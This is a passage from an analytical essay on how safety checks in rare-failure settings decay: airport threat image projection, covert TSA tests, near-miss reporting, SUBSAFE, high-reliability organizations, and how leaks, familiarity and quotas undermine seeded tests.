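Planting 60 cases among 10,000 records adds only 0.6% to the reading, though writing convincing cases takes longer. Reviewers would also see a problem about once every 168 records instead of once every 50,000, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

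In a seeded test, the tester can plant only the kinds of problem she has thought of. Suppose 70% of today's serious problems are of a new kind, which the team catches 20% of the time, and the rest are of an old kind, which it catches 95% of the time. If all the planted cases are of the old kind, the team will score 95% on the test while catching about 43% of the real problems. Someone therefore has to keep checking how closely the planted cases resemble the real ones.

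### False threats on airport screens

For years, airports have run seeded tests on a large scale with threat image projection, the software used in the airport study described earlier. It inserts fictional threats into images of real bags. When a screener flags a fictional threat, the system reveals that it isn't real, and the screener checks the bag again without it. European rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

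Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put a false threat into 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test:

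r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

In the formula, r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. At the airport, about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first indication. By the formula, 400 images would give about 0.9, which an employer should want before sending someone for retraining. If the same figures held for the review team, 60 planted cases would be too few to judge individuals. Each of the ten reviewers would see only six cases, giving a reliability of about 0.12, so a manager who disciplined the lowest-scoring reviewer would be acting mostly on chance.

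To check whether scores on projected images predict how well screeners find real weapons, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. On average, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. Projection scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or years, but they overstate how many real threats an airport would catch.

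*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) offers a likely reason. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 projected images, and by their ratings, 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. A screener can score well on projected threats by learning to spot these flaws, without getting better at finding real threats.

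### Undercover tests of American airports

Covert tests use real people and objects, so they also test pat-downs, bag searches and equipment. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US Department of Homeland Security testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The screeners stopped 3 of the 70 attempts, or about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 12%.

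The screeners worked for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress had created in 2001. Since then, nobody had brought down an airliner that left an American airport, even though checkpoints missed nearly everything the testers carried. No one could have discovered those failures by counting attacks.

The full results are classified, but the department's inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress in *TSA* that the tests covered eight airports of different sizes and that the results were consistent. The testers were auditors with no special training, which weakens the defense that only an expert could have got through. Roth also said that earlier tests of checked baggage screening found no improvement between 2009 and 2014, although the government spent more than $550 million on it over that period.

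In another round of tests in 2017, screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time. When reporters asked whether the failure rate was 80%, a source said they were "in the ballpark", according to Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*. The three catch rates, 79% at the European airport, 4% for the TSA in 2015 and perhaps 20% for the TSA in 2017, can't be compared directly, because the European figure covers only X-ray inspection and the tests may not have been equally hard. In Buser and her colleagues' data, the odds of catching the most difficult items were about an eighth of the odds for the easiest, so a screener who caught 90% of the easiest items would catch about half of the most difficult ones.

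A poor score also doesn't prove that checkpoints are useless. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier credits most of the improvement since 2001 to locked cockpit doors and to passengers who would now fight back. Jeffrey Price, who teaches aviation in Denver, replies that screening deters attackers, and that hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after universal screening began. Rahmanan notes that screening alone cannot be credited with the drop. Seeded tests cannot settle this argument because they measure whether a checkpoint would catch an attacker, not how many attackers it deters.

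Price also warns against judging today's checkpoints by old tests. Inspectors ran newer ones in 2025, but their department restricted a key finding to 13 people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that none of them was in the TSA's leadership, so the agency that had to fix the problem could not read about it. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for the TSA to say whether it agreed with his findings. Secrecy was an extreme obstacle, but ordinary slowness can also leave problems unfixed. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the TSA's own testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new repair process since 2015. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start.

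### Near-miss reporting

Reporting systems address a different cause of decay. People who narrowly escape an accident often have good reason to keep quiet. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the mountain on the same approach. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

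The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that seemed unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because few pilots would confess to the agency that can take away their license. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports and sends out warnings about hazards.

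Reporters also get some protection from punishment, so a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has a selfish reason to report it. The FAA does not use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it still imposes no fine or suspension on someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, provided that it was unintentional and the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

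For rare problems, the main advantage of shared reporting is that it pools reports from many teams. The review team meets one serious problem in five years, so even honest reviewers would have few near misses to report. A group of 500 similar teams would meet about 100 serious problems a year. If they shared their reports, a trick that fooled one team could be on every team's list within about a month.

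The number of reports is much harder to use than their content. It equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and both can change. If reports rise from 100 to 150 a year, there may have been 50% more events, or the share reported may have gone from 20% to 30% because people trust the system more. A fall is just as ambiguous. Immunity also affects what people choose to report, since they gain most by reporting events in which they may have broken a rule. The total therefore gives only a minimum for how often something happens.

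Near-miss stories are also more useful in some industries than in others. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) argue in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* that these stories help predict accidents in moderately safe systems, such as chemical plants and charter flights, because near misses and accidents there involve the same factors. In extremely safe systems, the remaining accidents tend to come from combinations of normal events that nobody thought worth reporting.

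A reporting system needs someone whose job is to look for patterns and who can insist on a change, because even good data can go unused. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found, in records from roughly the previous three years, 85 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The regulator could have run the same search before the collision.

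### Independence, stopping and fixed limits

Asymmetric feedback puts safety work at a disadvantage whenever one manager pays for both safety and production. Several structural remedies are meant to keep that manager from having to choose between the two. With a separate budget, a production manager who is short of money cannot make up the difference by cutting a reviewer. With a separate reporting line, reviewers are appraised by people whose own work is not delayed by the reviews.

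*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) models the pressures that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Safety work delayed launches, which gave NASA another reason to make safety a lower priority, and because no accident followed for a while, the cuts seemed harmless. One solution the paper suggests is to "anchor" safety work with standards that an outside body enforces, so that schedule and budget pressures cannot weaken it. The model predicts that this would help, but NASA's history is less encouraging, because the independent safety office created after Challenger did not prevent the loss of Columbia.

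The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is a more encouraging example. From 1915 to 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. After the last of these, the Thresher, sank with 129 men aboard, the navy divided authority over safety between three groups. Program managers control money and schedules, but they can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority accepts. A third group checks that the shipyards have done the work and can prove it. In the next 60 years the navy lost one more submarine, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

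At the old rate, the navy would have lost about 20 submarines in those 60 years, so luck is very unlikely to explain the change. Better designs, steel and training probably explain some of it. The program also deliberately covers only what keeps water out of the boat and lets it surface after a flood, so paperwork about minor hazards is less likely to draw attention away from the main one. Every year its staff study the loss of the Thresher, which helps keep them from forgetting it.

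A drawback of independence is that outsiders depend on the organization they are watching for information. Roth complained that the Justice Department had interpreted a law giving inspectors general access to "all records" as allowing less than full access. His office once had to wait 18 months for permission to compare a list of 900,000 airport workers with a government database of suspected terrorists. The comparison then found 73 workers with terrorism-related codes who held active passes to secure areas. The review team could have its own budget and director and still be useless if production staff chose which records it saw.

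Authority to stop work helps with the last step of a check, when an objection has to have some effect. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an American aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Dulac and his colleagues point out that a junior sailor can wave a plane off but cannot order it to land, and that the conditions for using this authority are simple. Using it also causes little disruption, at least in peacetime, because the pilot can usually circle and try again.

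A reviewer who holds up a product for two weeks is in a much weaker position, and may stop using an authority that disrupts colleagues' work so much. An organization could make stopping less disruptive by letting any reviewer halt work for one day, after which someone outside production would have to decide whether to resume. OpenAI's new stop rule, under which staff are expected to pause unless they can quickly show that an alert is false, follows similar reasoning.

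Limits fixed in advance are meant to prevent normalization of deviance. Before a medical trial starts, an independent board usually agrees how large a difference in deaths would make it recommend stopping. In 1989 such a board ended part of an American trial because patients on two heart drugs were dying at more than twice the rate of those on placebos. Doctors had prescribed the drugs widely because they believed the drugs saved lives, and without an agreed limit it would have been easier to explain the early deaths away. Before testing begins, the TSA's headquarters testers similarly write down which results they will exclude, so that nobody can discard an awkward one afterwards.

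How well a fixed limit works still depends on who can change it. Alaska Airlines had written limits on the time between greasings and inspections of its aircraft, but repeatedly extended them with the regulator's agreement. It helps to require anyone who wants a looser limit to justify it to an outsider, at a time when no deadline depends on the decision.

### Is decay inevitable?

In the mid-1980s, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began looking for organizations that could easily have had disasters but had not. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they started with the navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They called these high-reliability organizations.

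All three trained constantly, cross-checked critical decisions and sent important information through several channels. Senior people normally made the decisions, but in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem did. People who reported their own errors got rewards instead of blame. In a story often told in this research, a sailor lost a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported it, the ship sent its aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day his commander praised him in front of the others.

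Later writers added the idea of "preoccupation with failure", a habit of treating success as a reason for suspicion. If whole organizations can keep this up for decades, people can resist the tendency to decay.

Commercial aviation also suggests that rare accidents don't always breed carelessness, and it has better data. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a passenger flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. If rare accidents always bred carelessness, the decline should have reversed long ago. Better engines, radar and warning systems explain part of the decline, so the figures do not show that every check stayed as strong as before. But aviation also uses many of the remedies described here, including seeded tests. Airline pilots regularly face engine failures in a simulator, most of which they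 will never meet in the air, and they can lose their license if they fail.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson are unconvinced by the Berkeley research, starting with its definition of a highly reliable organization. Roberts had suggested that an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They reply that almost any hazardous business still operating would qualify, because something could go wrong every second. They would compare accident rates instead, and aircraft carrier landings have a relatively high one.

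Critics' main objection to the Berkeley research is that the organizations it studied had easier problems than most. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresees (interactive complexity) and trouble spreads faster than people can respond (tight coupling). Air traffic control seemed to be an exception, but it is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving generous gaps between aircraft. Its staff also understand their technology almost completely. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with waivers for more than 3,000 of its 4,000 or so most critical components.

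The carriers also had easier goals. The researchers watched them in peacetime, when landing aircraft safely was most of the job and a captain could call off flying in bad weather. A company that has to sell something cannot put safety first in that sense, because the safest choice would be never to open. High-reliability research also recommends backups, but these protect only against failures that happen separately. An airliner flying out of Miami once lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off all three oil plugs.

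Some of these criticisms are more damaging than others. Dulac and his colleagues themselves think other organizations should copy much of the carriers' safety culture, and they also reject Perrow's pessimism, because engineers can often remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Roberts acknowledges that most of the research is on organizations already thought to be reliable, which makes it hard to know whether less reliable ones do the same things. The Berkeley researchers also knew little about how their three organizations had worked in the past, so they could hardly have measured decay.

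For the review team, the most serious limitation of this research is that it studies organizations whose lapses are easy to see. Roberts quotes her colleague Gene Rochlin, who includes among the defining features of such an organization that people notice and criticize any decline "almost immediately". On a carrier, for example, planes land all day in front of a large crew. High-reliability organizations show that people can stay careful for decades when their lapses are visible, but they provide much less evidence about functions whose lapses are hidden. SUBSAFE is probably a closer match, because it had to prevent something that had happened only once in three years.

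Hospitals have tried hard to copy the high-reliability model. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019, last reviewed 2024), an introduction from the US government's health-quality agency, says that few studies report how high-reliability principles have affected patients. It mentions a Canadian health system that had fewer falls, pressure injuries and infections a year after adopting a high-reliability plan, and another hospital whose infections fell. Encouraging nurses to suggest changes was associated with fewer drug errors. These results are hopeful, but the plans may not explain the improvements, because a hospital that adopts a new plan usually changes several things at once, and often does so after a bad year. The results also concern harm that hospitals can count every month, so they may not apply to failures that are invisible.

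### How the remedies decay

A seeded test loses value when people can tell it is a test. In April 2006 a TSA official sent staff an e-mail with the subject line "Notice of Possible Security Test". It described the testers' methods and appearance, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). The inspector general's report, DHS OIG (2009), found that TSA officials had made no effort to report the leak.

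Most leaks are less blatant. When GAO's staff watched airports test their own screeners, the official in charge at one airport stood at the checkpoint, which may have alerted the screeners to the test. At another, a screener explained that the testers always used the same bag. When headquarters staff whom the screeners didn't know ran the same tests, the screeners' detection rates at checkpoints were consistently lower. The TSA had been sending the higher figures from the airports' own tests to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

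A team can appear to improve because its reviewers have learned to recognize the planted cases. Suppose they recognize a third of the planted cases as fakes and flag all of those, and catch 70% of the problems that look real. Their score on the planted cases is then 80%. Two years later they recognize 60% of the fakes, and their score has risen to 88%, though they are no better at finding real problems. This may partly explain the four-year rise in scores at Buser's airport, mentioned earlier. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but at that minimum rate 60% of the original images would still have been in use after four years. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

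Scores become unreliable faster when rewards or penalties depend on them. Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to how many projected images they catch. The easiest way for a reviewer to catch every planted case is to object to every record, so a catch rate means little without a count of false alarms. The system at Buser's airport could not provide that count because it did not separate false alarms from bags that screeners had rightly stopped for items such as large bottles of liquid.

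Quotas can also undermine near-miss reporting. If a manager asks each of ten reviewers for two reports a month, 240 will arrive in a year. That total will make the team look open about problems, but most of the reports will describe a loose cable or a confusing form, and whoever reads them will have less time for the one that matters.

Rotation, surprise and outside testers can slow this decay. Rotating testers keeps them from growing friendly with the people they test, and rotating reviewers brings in people who have not learned what the fakes look like. But new testers have less experience and may not know which problems are hard to spot. Surprise works mainly the first time in each place. The TSA's headquarters testers tell the local director only just before they begin, test several checkpoints at the same moment and then leave, because they have found no reliable way to stop the news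 from spreading. They also exclude results from any screener who has seen the same test item before.

Outside testers have less reason to want a good score, as was true of the Gujarat auditors once the plants stopped paying them. Their tests can also check the tests run by insiders. In 2018 the TSA began to judge airport directors partly on whether their own detection rates came close to those found by headquarters, so a director who ran easy tests would look worse. This works only while the outside tests stay hard, and none of these measures helps with a kind of problem that no tester has imagined.

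Testing also costs money, and after several years of good scores someone will suggest doing less of it. The accident log looks the same when a review team stops working, but if the seeded tests stop, their score will be missing from the next report and anyone expecting it can ask why.
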